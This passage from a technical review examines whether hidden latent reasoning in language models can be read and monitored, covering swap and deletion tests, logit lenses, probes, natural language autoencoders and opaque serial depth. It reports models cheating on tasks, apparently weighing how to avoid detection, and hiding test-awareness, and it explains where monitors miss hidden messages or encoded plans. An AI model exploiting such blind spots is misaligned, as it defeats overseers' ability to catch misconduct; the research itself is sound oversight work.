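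By contrast, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that continuous thoughts faithfully encode reasoning steps and can steer the answer. A linear map could predict the hidden states of written steps from the thoughts. Small edits to the thoughts, towards the correct answer, changed up to 24.1% of answers. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose those edits, so this result too shows what the model can read.

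The study's own deletion and swap tests suggest that the model makes little use of the latent thoughts. Deleting all of them changed 10.7% of answers. Swapping in another problem's thoughts changed 2.5%, while the same swap with written reasoning changed 95%. The study also reports the change in the answer's log-probability, which can be roughly converted to bits. If the logarithms are natural, deleting the thoughts lowered it by about 0.2 bits per answer, swapping them by less than 0.1, and swapping written reasoning by 6.5. These are averages, so the thoughts could still matter a great deal on a few problems.

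### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

*The Weight of Silence* tests one model under six conditions at two stages of its training. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, reads a chess position, produces four continuous thoughts in place of two sections of its written analysis, then writes the other three sections and a move. The score is the share of its moves that are legal across 100 positions.

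| Thoughts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Deleted | 44% | 57% |
| Deleted, with padding tokens in their place | 39% | 53% |
| All zeros | 1% | 9% |

The content of the thoughts made no measurable difference at either stage. The collapse with zeros seems to come from unfamiliar input, because random noise contains no more information about the board than zeros do, and it did no harm. Another run of the unaltered final model scored 61%, so even a three-point gap can come from tiny numerical differences between runs. A repeat of the tests on the final model with 1,000 positions found a small but real drop in score from deletion, and still none from noise or the fixed vector.

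The fixed vector worked so well because thoughts about different boards were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They were already this similar before reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights without teaching it to use its thoughts.

This result comes from a single training run, and the model may have had little use for the thoughts on this task. It found the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as picking legal moves at random would, and it still wrote most of its analysis in words.

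The paper also reports contrary results from Switch, a mathematics model based on Qwen3-8B. Replacing Switch's latent thoughts with random vectors of the right length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19, and using zeros lowered it from 100% to 33.3%. The baseline is 100% because the test used only problems that Switch had solved with its latent step. This exaggerates the losses, since a disturbance can only lower the score. But the loss from random vectors suggests that Switch depends more on its thoughts than the chess model does.

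### An audit with four properties

These studies all use different tests, which makes them hard to compare. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) propose a common audit. They call a set of thoughts valid if it can replace written reasoning without changing what follows, and if two contexts share a thought exactly when they lead to the same distribution of outputs. They prove that, for a finite set of inputs, validity is equivalent to four properties.

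*Causality* means that the thought can stand in for the text. The audit replaces the written reasoning with the thought and measures how far the model's predictions for the end of its output move, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The share of reasoning recovered is

R = 1 − KL(with the thought) / KL(with nothing).

If the divergence is 2.0 with the text removed and 0.5 with the thought in its place, R is 0.75. To pass, R must be closer to 1 than to a random vector's score. A thought from another question is a further control.

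*Minimality* means that the thought keeps only the information from the question that is needed to produce the output. The audit gives the model the thought and measures how well the model can predict the output and how well it can restate the question. An ideal thought scores 1 on predicting the output and doesn't improve the model's ability to restate the question.

*Separability* means that thoughts leading to different outputs differ from each other. The audit fits a linear map from thoughts to numerical summaries of the outputs' meaning. It then takes new pairs of questions from the same task and checks whether the map places each thought closer to its own outputs than to the other question's outputs.

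*Stability* means that a thought reflects the range of answers the model might give, regardless of their wording. The model answers each question eight times, and the audit groups the answers by meaning. It then tests whether the thought shows whether they form one group or several. The audit does not yet measure whether different wordings of the same answer give the same thought. For both separability and stability, the thought has to do better than an embedding of the question alone.

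Seddik and Fard tested three training-free methods on five models and 23 reasoning tasks: Soft Thinking, Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise, and feeding raw hidden states back into an ordinary model. None of the three satisfied any of the four properties. They also tested three trained methods on GSM8K. CODI and SIM-CoT, a related method that supervises every thought, satisfied every property except minimality. CoLaR, which compresses the reasoning into fewer steps, satisfied only separability and stability.

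An auditor should give most weight to causality, because it is the only one of the four that tests whether the vector changes what the model later predicts within its reasoning. CODI passes on causality, which agrees with the results of Aswal and colleagues on the same dataset. The failures on minimality are harder to interpret. The models could recover little about the output or the question from a thought, but a model may be able to use information that it cannot restate.

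### How a method can improve scores without using its vectors

A benchmark gain has at least three possible sources besides the content of the vectors. The training may improve the weights, the extra positions may allow more computation, or the method may change when the model stops, as Soft Thinking's stopping rule does.

In the original Coconut experiments, GPT-2's gain on GSM8K over answering directly can be roughly divided into 5 points from the training stages, 2.5 from the extra positions that pause tokens provide, and 10 from feeding back the hidden state. On ProsQA, feeding back the hidden state added only 0.4 points over pause tokens.

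Comparison with a pause-token model isolates the effect of feedback, provided that both models go through the same training stages and have the same number of positions. It doesn't quite settle whether the finished model uses the vectors that are fed back. Feedback also changes how gradients flow during training, so it could produce better weights even if the finished model doesn't use those vectors. Swapping in another problem's thoughts at test time checks for this. A convincing claim needs both a gain over the pause-token model and a drop in performance after the swap.

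Coconut on arithmetic nearly meets both conditions, with the restoration test in place of the swap. The clearest result at a larger scale comes from the agents of Zou, Qi and colleagues, whose accuracy on MATH-500 nearly halved when their thoughts were replaced with those from another problem. *CALR* is designed to ensure that the answer depends on the vectors. It trains them through a reader that is not given the question, so information about the problem can reach the answer only through the vectors. With 32 vectors, a version that produces both the thoughts and the answer scored 63.8% on a GSM8K dataset, compared with 37.8% for RoT, whose vectors contained almost nothing specific to the problem.

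Thoughts therefore carry information in some models, mostly those whose training ties the thoughts to written steps. They can do this without holding several lines of reasoning at once. Zou, Qi and colleagues' agents need their thoughts, but they did almost as well with one token per thought.

### The best case for superposition

The strongest evidence that one vector can hold several paths comes from small transformers that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. After each thought, the correct next node had the highest probability, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share, and the balance changed from step to step as a search would require. Deleting the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model, and from 91.2% to 34.1% in a twelve-layer model with the same depth and width as GPT-2.

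The deletion figures probably overstate how much the paths matter. This version of the training taught the model to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. The model may therefore use the number of thoughts to determine which node to name, and with no thoughts it might name a node too early on the path. The 13.8% score fits this explanation, since guessing between two candidates would give 50%. Swapping the thoughts instead of deleting them would change their content but keep their number.

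Width matters more than depth in these models. Two models with about 15 million parameters each were compared over three runs. The one with two layers and 768 dimensions averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without them. The one with twelve layers and 320 dimensions averaged 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without them, so it hardly used its thoughts. This agrees with the theory of Zhu, Hao and colleagues, because a wider vector can hold more node embeddings before they overlap.

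Leading language models are much wider than that, so lack of room probably isn't what prevents superposition in them. Pretraining on text is the more likely cause. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed even mixtures of random tokens into Pythia-1B at successive points in pretraining, and the model's predictions became steadily more concentrated on one token. But learning to write out steps doesn't necessarily rule out superposition, since the small models still showed signs of it when they learned to do this before switching to latent thoughts.

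In DiffusionGemma, which was trained with mixtures as inputs, a runner-up letter also changed a later answer. Most of the negative results come from models that first learned to predict text and were given vectors afterwards, often with little or no training on them. These results are poor evidence about a model that learns to use feedback during pretraining, such as the full-bandwidth transformer, so an auditor would have to run the swap test on such a model directly.

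## Turning the vectors into text and testing a monitor

Swapping one problem's thoughts for another's can show that a model depends on them, but not what they contain. To learn that, an auditor has to turn the vectors into readable text. Methods range from printing a short list of tokens to training a second language model to describe the vector in sentences. The stronger methods can read more kinds of vector, but they can also produce fluent descriptions that are wrong, so each method needs a check.

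### Top tokens

The simplest tool works only on soft tokens. An auditor prints the largest of the probabilities that went into each one.

In DiffusionGemma, these lists can reveal a decision well before it appears in the text. Engels and colleagues asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, it gave every position beyond 55 a probability of almost 1 of being padding, and the finished answer was 50 tokens long. An auditor can estimate the length by adding up each position's probability of not being padding. If four positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.3 tokens.

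To find out what the other leading tokens were, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They let it write up to four canvases and made it use all 48 steps. At every step and position they took the tokens that passed each of the two truncation limits that had left performance unchanged (the top eight, or a probability above 3%). They put each token in the first of these categories that fitted:

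1. It is the final token at that position.
2. It is the final token at a position up to ten places away.
3. It is similar to the final token at that position, meaning that it is among that token's 50 nearest neighbours in a related model's embedding table.
4. It is similar to a final token nearby.
5. It is none of these, and counts as uninterpretable.

The second category is needed because the model sometimes selects a word before it selects the word's position. When Engels and colleagues asked for a function that checks for balanced brackets, the word "bracket" had some probability at many positions in the function's description before its position was settled.

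Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of the tokens fit one of the first four categories, even in the earliest steps. Under the top-eight rule, many fit none of them, especially in later steps, when the seven tokens below the leading one were nearly arbitrary. They are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

The categories are broad, but they cover at most 21 final tokens and 50 neighbours of each, or 1,071 of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. A token drawn uniformly at random would fit less than 1% of the time. Common words and punctuation would fit much more often, so a better baseline would compare the tokens with the finished text of a different answer.

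A token that fits can still carry a hidden message. If the model could pick any of 50 near-synonyms as its runner-up, its choice could carry up to log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, and the sorting would still count the runner-up as a harmless guess at the final word. To check how the model uses a token, an auditor has to change the token and see whether the later text changes as expected. The letter experiment included this kind of test, and extra probability on H changed the next letter from J to K.

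Intermediate tokens matter most when they never reach the finished text. In the number puzzle where DiffusionGemma had to write "Gold" for any final digit 3, for example, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model still needs the 13 to compute the next term, 8 + 13, so it often kept the 3 as a placeholder until the later terms had settled. Sometimes "Gold" rose only to second or third place among the candidate tokens, and the 3 stayed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes from left to right, can't do this task without written reasoning, so DiffusionGemma seems to use its denoising steps in place of some of that reasoning.

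### The logit lens on continuous thoughts

The logit lens turns a continuous thought into token probabilities, as if the model were about to choose a token from it. Suppose the thought is (2, 1, 5), and the vectors that score *left*, *right* and *wait* are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). If we leave out a rescaling step that real models apply first, the scores are 2, 1 and −3, and the probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The third number in the thought doesn't affect any score, so the lens would give the same probabilities if that number were 50, and would miss any information the model stored there.

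*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applies the lens to GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, each with six thoughts. It looks for whole solutions to school word problems rather than single numbers. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps to find her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A program starts from the answer, 70, and looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. It counts the solution as found only if every number appears in a suitable order.

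| What the search looked for | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| The standard solution, in the thoughts alone | 54% | 5% |
| Any known solution, in the thoughts alone | 65% | 8% |
| Any known solution, taking starting numbers from the question if needed | 93% | 71% |
| Any of five solutions to other problems, with the same allowance | 7% | 2% |
| Any known solution when the model's answer was wrong, with the same allowance | 36% | 24% |

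The first four rows cover problems the model answered correctly. CODI scores low in the first two rows mainly because its thoughts hold intermediate results without repeating the numbers in the question.

The fourth row checks for plausible nonsense, since a lens that shows enough numbers will match almost any solution. This check is too easy to pass, because solutions to other problems mostly use other numbers. Wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers would be a harder test. Finding a number in a thought also doesn't prove that the model used it there, as the results with pause tokens showed. An auditor could test this by editing the thought so that the lens shows 50 instead of 30, and checking whether the answer rises from 70 to 90.

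Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that their figures are a lower bound on how readable the thoughts are. In one case, the model seemed to add 36, 40 and 46 in a single step, which was valid but not on the list of known solutions. In another, the lens couldn't show a percentage because it reads only one token at a time. These are fair points, but the method worked worst on longer problems, where oversight is most needed. For correct answers, its success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. The search also needs a known solution, so it can confirm that a model reasoned as expected but can't discover unexpected reasoning.

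Less selective tests give lower figures. When Chang and colleagues passed averaged blocks of thoughts through the model's output layer, the top token matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time. This is better than chance, but a transcript with that error rate would be hard to follow.

Vectors from the middle of a network need a different lens, because later layers will still transform them. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer, on average across many texts, and uses that estimate to convert the vector before scoring tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations (vectors from inside the network) and mostly discarding the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, the new version was better at finding the intermediate results the model uses. Engels and colleagues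 had trouble using the ordinary logit lens inside DiffusionGemma's layers. However, the researchers who repeated their truncation experiment found that a Jacobian lens fitted to Gemma 4 largely worked on DiffusionGemma.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property of a vector. The usual kind computes

p = σ(w·z + b),

where z is the vector, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. If w is (1, −1), b is 0 and z is (2, 0.5), then p = σ(1.5) = 0.82. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the next token. The property need not correspond to any single word, either. But the auditor has to decide what to look for and provide labelled examples.

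Probes often fail by learning a feature that merely accompanies the property they are meant to detect. A probe for harmful intent, for example, might learn to detect violent words. Testing the probe on cases where that feature is absent, or is the same with and without the property, can reveal this error.

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, built this kind of test for continuous thoughts, using a GPT-2 version of Coconut and 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral way to reason about it. Ramjee trained a separate probe on each of six thoughts, from cases where the model's output also showed which kind of reasoning it had done, and then tested the probes on new scenarios where the output was nearly always harmless whatever the reasoning. A probe that had only learned to predict the output would do no better than chance (50%) on these new scenarios.

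| Thought | Accuracy where outputs differ | Accuracy where outputs look alike | AUROC where outputs look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0.651 |

The paper's text reports transfer accuracy above 88% for every thought, but its figures show this only for the first thought. A monitor that read only the last thought before the answer would miss most of the signal.

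Ramjee's explanation is that the model plans early and then suppresses the harmful plan as it approaches a harmless output. A simpler explanation is that the probes may have detected a trace of the prompt that faded from one thought to the next, since the prompts for the two kinds of reasoning contained different cues in both the probes' training data and their test data. A control with an equally distinctive but meaningless cue would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, Ramjee induced the behaviour deliberately in a model of 124 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well probes would detect misaligned reasoning that arose by itself in a large model.

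An accuracy of 89.4% can also mean that most alarms are false when misaligned reasoning is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses involve misaligned reasoning, and the probe is wrong 10.6% of the time both on those responses and on the rest. It would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 1,060 false alarms. The probe could still be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely.

Auditors may be able to reuse existing probes on DiffusionGemma. In the study that included the repeated truncation experiment, probes trained on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts largely kept their accuracy when applied to DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma is a retrained version of Gemma 4, so a diffusion model trained from scratch might need new probes.

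### Models that describe vectors in words

The most flexible tools use a language model to read the vector. An activation oracle is a model trained to take an activation as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced this tool at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

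1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts both parts to bring ĥ closer to h.

If the description leaves out something important about the vector, the reconstruction should be less accurate. The descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with independent methods. Anthropic reports that when another model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, the descriptions showed it considering how to avoid detection.

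A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify a vector while describing it falsely. For example, the verbaliser could write "Berlin" for every vector about Paris and "Paris" for every vector about Berlin. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, it would reconstruct those vectors perfectly from descriptions that were all wrong.

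This happened in an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The training normally starts from another model's guesses about what an activation might mean, but researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A subtler error, such as describing a plausible motive that the model didn't have, would be much harder to notice.

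Auditors therefore need checks that don't rely on reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, using templated stories and marketplace scenes for which the researchers know what each activation should contain. The researchers also train new probes on the activations to test whether the information can be read from them.

Swapping the vector is a check that takes less work. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks a fixed list of candidate phrases by how well they match an activation, then swaps in a different activation to see whether the ranking changes. If an activation oracle gives the same answer after a swap, the answer came from the question or the oracle's priors. Questions with known answers would catch an oracle whose answers depend on the vector but are wrong.

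Another possible error is text inversion, in which the reader works out the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it. The description may be accurate but adds nothing for an overseer who already has the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models that each avoided saying a secret word, such as *moon*. Verbalisers trained on the original models, before fine-tuning, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They can't have simply copied the word, because it didn't appear in the text, but they could have guessed it from hints there. Comparing the verbaliser with a model that sees only the text would measure how much the vector adds.

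More training doesn't reliably solve these problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal knowledge a model hasn't stated, show that a hint misled it, or expose something it made up. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell. They also developed extensions that let the tool use several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims, which improved its scores on their tests.

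*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the goal of reconstructing a single vector. Suppose one description fits activations that are always near 0, and another fits activations that are either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two descriptions. The paper's alternative is to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

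Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that translating internal activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic's production monitors build on it. But Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing even without continuous thoughts, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

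For now, it makes sense to treat a generated description as a lead to follow up with a probe or an intervention. Engels and colleagues suggest trying natural language autoencoders on DiffusionGemma, but relied on token lists in their own analysis.

### Why readable information may not be enough

Better translation gives a monitor more to read, but the monitor can still be wrong. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that mutual information between the reasoning and the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

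Suppose a model writes programs and half of them cheat on their tests. Whether a program cheats is one bit of information. If the model's reasoning reads the same either way, it has no mutual information with the cheating, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning can do no better than guess. If the model writes "plan A" when it is going to cheat and "plan B" when it isn't, the reasoning contains the full bit, but a monitor can't extract it without information about what the labels mean. The paper calls this kind of shortfall the *information gap*. Now suppose the model writes plainly that it will return the expected test results without doing the calculation. The monitor can extract this information, but its instructions mention only deleted tests, so it doesn't flag the program. This is *elicitation error*, the difference between how the monitor judges what it reads and how an ideal monitor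 would.

There is also a minimum amount of information for any given accuracy. For an even yes-or-no question, a monitor that is right with probability a needs at least

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits. That comes to 0.53 bits for 90% accuracy and 0.92 bits for 99%. One continuous thought has room for thousands of times as much, so a poor monitor can't blame the size of the vector.

A translation made from the vector alone can't contain more information about the cheating than the vector does. It can make that information easier to use, which narrows the information gap, but elicitation error will remain unless the monitor also has better instructions or training. The paper reduces both the gap and the error by training the monitored model. One method rewards reasoning that helps a monitor judge correctly. The other needs no labels and rewards mutual information between the reasoning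 and the output, given the prompt. Both made monitors significantly more accurate. The methods were designed for written reasoning, so applying them to a model that reasons in vectors would first require a reliable translation into text.

### The same monitoring tests for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 by giving a monitor each model's full written response, both reasoning and answer. They used a public set of tests, which come in three types.

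In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's behaviour, the monitor should be able to detect this from the text. In a process test, every correct solution must use one of a few known methods, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor looks for signs of the method used. In an outcome test, the result is enough to establish what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have tampered with them, and the monitor looks for evidence of the tampering.

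The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. The two models were similarly monitorable on this measure.

The result covers only six of the twelve datasets. Five intervention datasets dropped out because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change for a comparison. The only outcome dataset, where a model may falsely claim to have read a chart, dropped out because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The other six cover hints in mathematics and science questions, one kind of deference to the user's opinion, and the use of known theorems. Because the chart test and a test of deliberately wrong answers were among those that dropped out, the comparison gives no evidence about whether a monitor would notice DiffusionGemma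 lying about its work or underperforming on purpose.

DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Engels and colleagues couldn't make the lengths equal because neither model has a setting for how long it thinks. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning probably lowered its score. It might have scored higher than Gemma 4 if their reasoning had been equally long.

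The biggest gap in the evidence is that the responses spanned many canvases. Only finished text passes from one canvas to the next, so over a long response DiffusionGemma reasons much like an ordinary model. Its hidden computation happens between the denoising steps of a single canvas, and these tests hardly isolate it. A model that could solve a problem within one 256-token canvas might be much harder to monitor, and so might a future model with a larger canvas.

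Some evidence suggests that it matters which parts of a canvas settle first. The study that repeated the truncation experiment replaced parts of DiffusionGemma's written reasoning with random tokens and counted how often the answer changed. On easier problems, the answer tended to stay the same, and it had usually settled before the reasoning did. On harder problems, the answer depended more on the reasoning and settled after it. A monitor that reads only the finished text can't detect which settled first, because the reasoning comes before the answer in the text either way.

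Engels and colleagues propose new tests that fit within one canvas. An auditor could run each test twice, first giving the monitor only the finished text, then adding the leading tokens from every step. If the monitor did better with the extra tokens, the finished text must have left out something the monitor needed. The second run would involve much more reading, though, since eight tokens per position over 12 steps come to 24,576 tokens for every 256 in the answer.

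## Counting the computation done between readable states

A model can do a lot of hidden reasoning through a very narrow channel if it uses the channel many times. Suppose a prompt lists 1,024 numbered cards, each of which names another card, and the task is to start at card 1 and move to the named card 1,000 times. Between moves, the model has to remember only the number of the current card, which takes 10 bits. That is less than one ordinary token can carry, yet it is enough for 1,000 hidden moves. The channel passes 10,000 bits in total, far fewer than the 65,536 that a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can store. But a model that passes such a vector only once gets only one more run through its layers to work on it.

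So an auditor who has measured the bits per step also needs to know how long a chain of computation can get before it has to pass through a readable state.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this length in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat everything a model computes for an answer as one circuit of gates and wires. Each gate does a simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the wires carry the results to other gates. The auditor marks the points in the circuit that people can read. The opaque serial depth is the number of gates on the longest path from one marked point to the next.

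Only steps that have to happen one after another add to the depth. Computing a + b + c + d takes three additions but only two steps, because a + b and c + d can be computed at the same time. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four numbers each, and one output. After each hidden layer, an operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

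- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights (1 step) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 2.
- The second layer multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The network could also run three times, with each output becoming the next input. The opaque serial depth would still be 9 if people could read the numbers passed between runs, but 27 if they couldn't, even though the network does the same computation in both cases.

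Strictly, the definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out giant lookup tables, which could produce any answer in a few steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so researchers build the shallowest one they can and report its depth as an upper bound. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator they released.

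In an ordinary transformer, longer texts hardly increase the depth. Doubling the text adds only 8 to the hand-calculated figure for Gemma 3 1B, because attention can add up contributions from many positions in parallel. Unreadable continuous thoughts multiply the depth by the number of thoughts. If the model keeps rewriting a memory of unreadable vectors from one conversation to the next, the depth has no limit.

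### DiffusionGemma's two depths

Engels and colleagues set the text length to 256,000 tokens and ran the calculator on DiffusionGemma and on Gemma 4 26B A4B, the left-to-right model it came from. They counted the self-conditioning vectors first as unreadable and then as readable.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
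| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable, 12 to 16 steps | about 160,000 to 210,000 | 7.6 to 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The count restarts at every denoising step if the vectors are readable; otherwise, an unread path can run through all 48 steps of a canvas. The two published figures for DiffusionGemma differ by 584,445, which is exactly 12,435 for each of the 47 extra steps. The remaining 11,136 in each figure is presumably the pass that reads the prompt. The third row of the table uses these two numbers to estimate the depth for a typical canvas, which stops after 12 to 16 steps.

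The weights and software are the same in every DiffusionGemma row. The ratio falls from 28.6 to 1.1 only because Engels and colleagues judge that people can read the vectors. They base this on their findings that a few tokens per position preserve performance and that most of those tokens make sense. That is decent evidence, but the depth figure can't reflect partial confidence in it, because the auditor has to call the vectors either readable or unreadable. If 85% of the tokens make sense, the depth doesn't fall by 85%. The lower figure also strictly applies to a version of the model that passes only those few tokens, while the released software passes the full vectors.

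Even when a model's states are readable, they may not show how it got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft has 8 as the answer at one step and 7 at the next. A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why.

Small differences in depth mean little, because these figures are all upper bounds. The calculator gives 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, well below the figure for the 26B model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded from an earlier comparison that such models probably have lower depth than others. The calculator may be counting the selection of parameters inefficiently.

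### Redwood's test looks at where a state came from

On 10 September 2026, Redwood Research published a stricter version of the measure, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, later expanded. They don't ask whether anyone can read a state. They count it as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
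- It can take only values that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a fixed purpose.
- Nobody has changed the model to treat those values as a different kind of data.

They also require that training never sends gradients back through the state, since gradients could reshape it into a private code.

A developer can apply this test before training a model, using only the design and the training plan. But the test doesn't account for later changes to the text, so if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the gibberish still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to detect changes in architecture, and they recommend measuring monitorability separately.

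Soft tokens fail the second condition. Pretraining gives meanings to *left* and *right*, but not to a vector 60% of the way from one to the other. Multiplex Thinking, which draws several ordinary tokens and adds their embeddings, also fails, because the model has to read the sum as a combination of possible next words, which it never had to do in pretraining. It fails even though the names of the drawn tokens describe each vector completely. DiffusionGemma fails too. Sheffield and colleagues know about the experiments on its vectors and consider such work worthwhile, but they doubt that it can fully replace written reasoning and expect it to become less effective in larger models.

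Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify soft tokens as readable because they are built from tokens and the training hasn't changed. This argument is fair for Soft Thinking, which runs existing models without retraining them. It doesn't cover SofT-GRPO and similar methods, which train the model on mixtures of tokens.

Much of this disagreement is about when the test takes place. A developer choosing between designs has no finished model to experiment on, so a rule based on origins makes sense. An auditor with a finished model can do better by testing it, though the result may not hold after more training.

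The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could put a natural language autoencoder between every two steps to convert each hidden state into English and back. The model would then appear to pass on only text, but the text could just be a code for the hidden state.

### Redwood's formula for one open model

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

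L is the number of layers, d is the size of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums each layer computes.

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a hidden state of 1,152 numbers and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The logarithms are 11 and 15, so the depth is about

26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

A more careful count gives a depth of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model because their gates are weaker than Redwood's. A single Redwood gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can combine several operations. Depths from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

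With 1,000 continuous thoughts, a model of this size would have a depth of nearly two million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that continues, they expect depth to double only every three to four years.

The measure counts steps but not how much computation each one does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs a normalisation routine twice, with a depth of 100 each time. The routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. The flaw is small compared with the thousandfold increase from continuous thoughts, but it would matter if the disputed difference were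 a factor of two.

### The full-bandwidth transformer's depth

The full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds back the top hidden state along with each sampled token, is one of Redwood's main examples of a design with high opaque depth. Wang and colleagues write that the feedback brings "no added asymptotic depth at decoding time". Both claims are right because Redwood counts only the paths that don't pass through sampled tokens, while Wang and colleagues count all paths.

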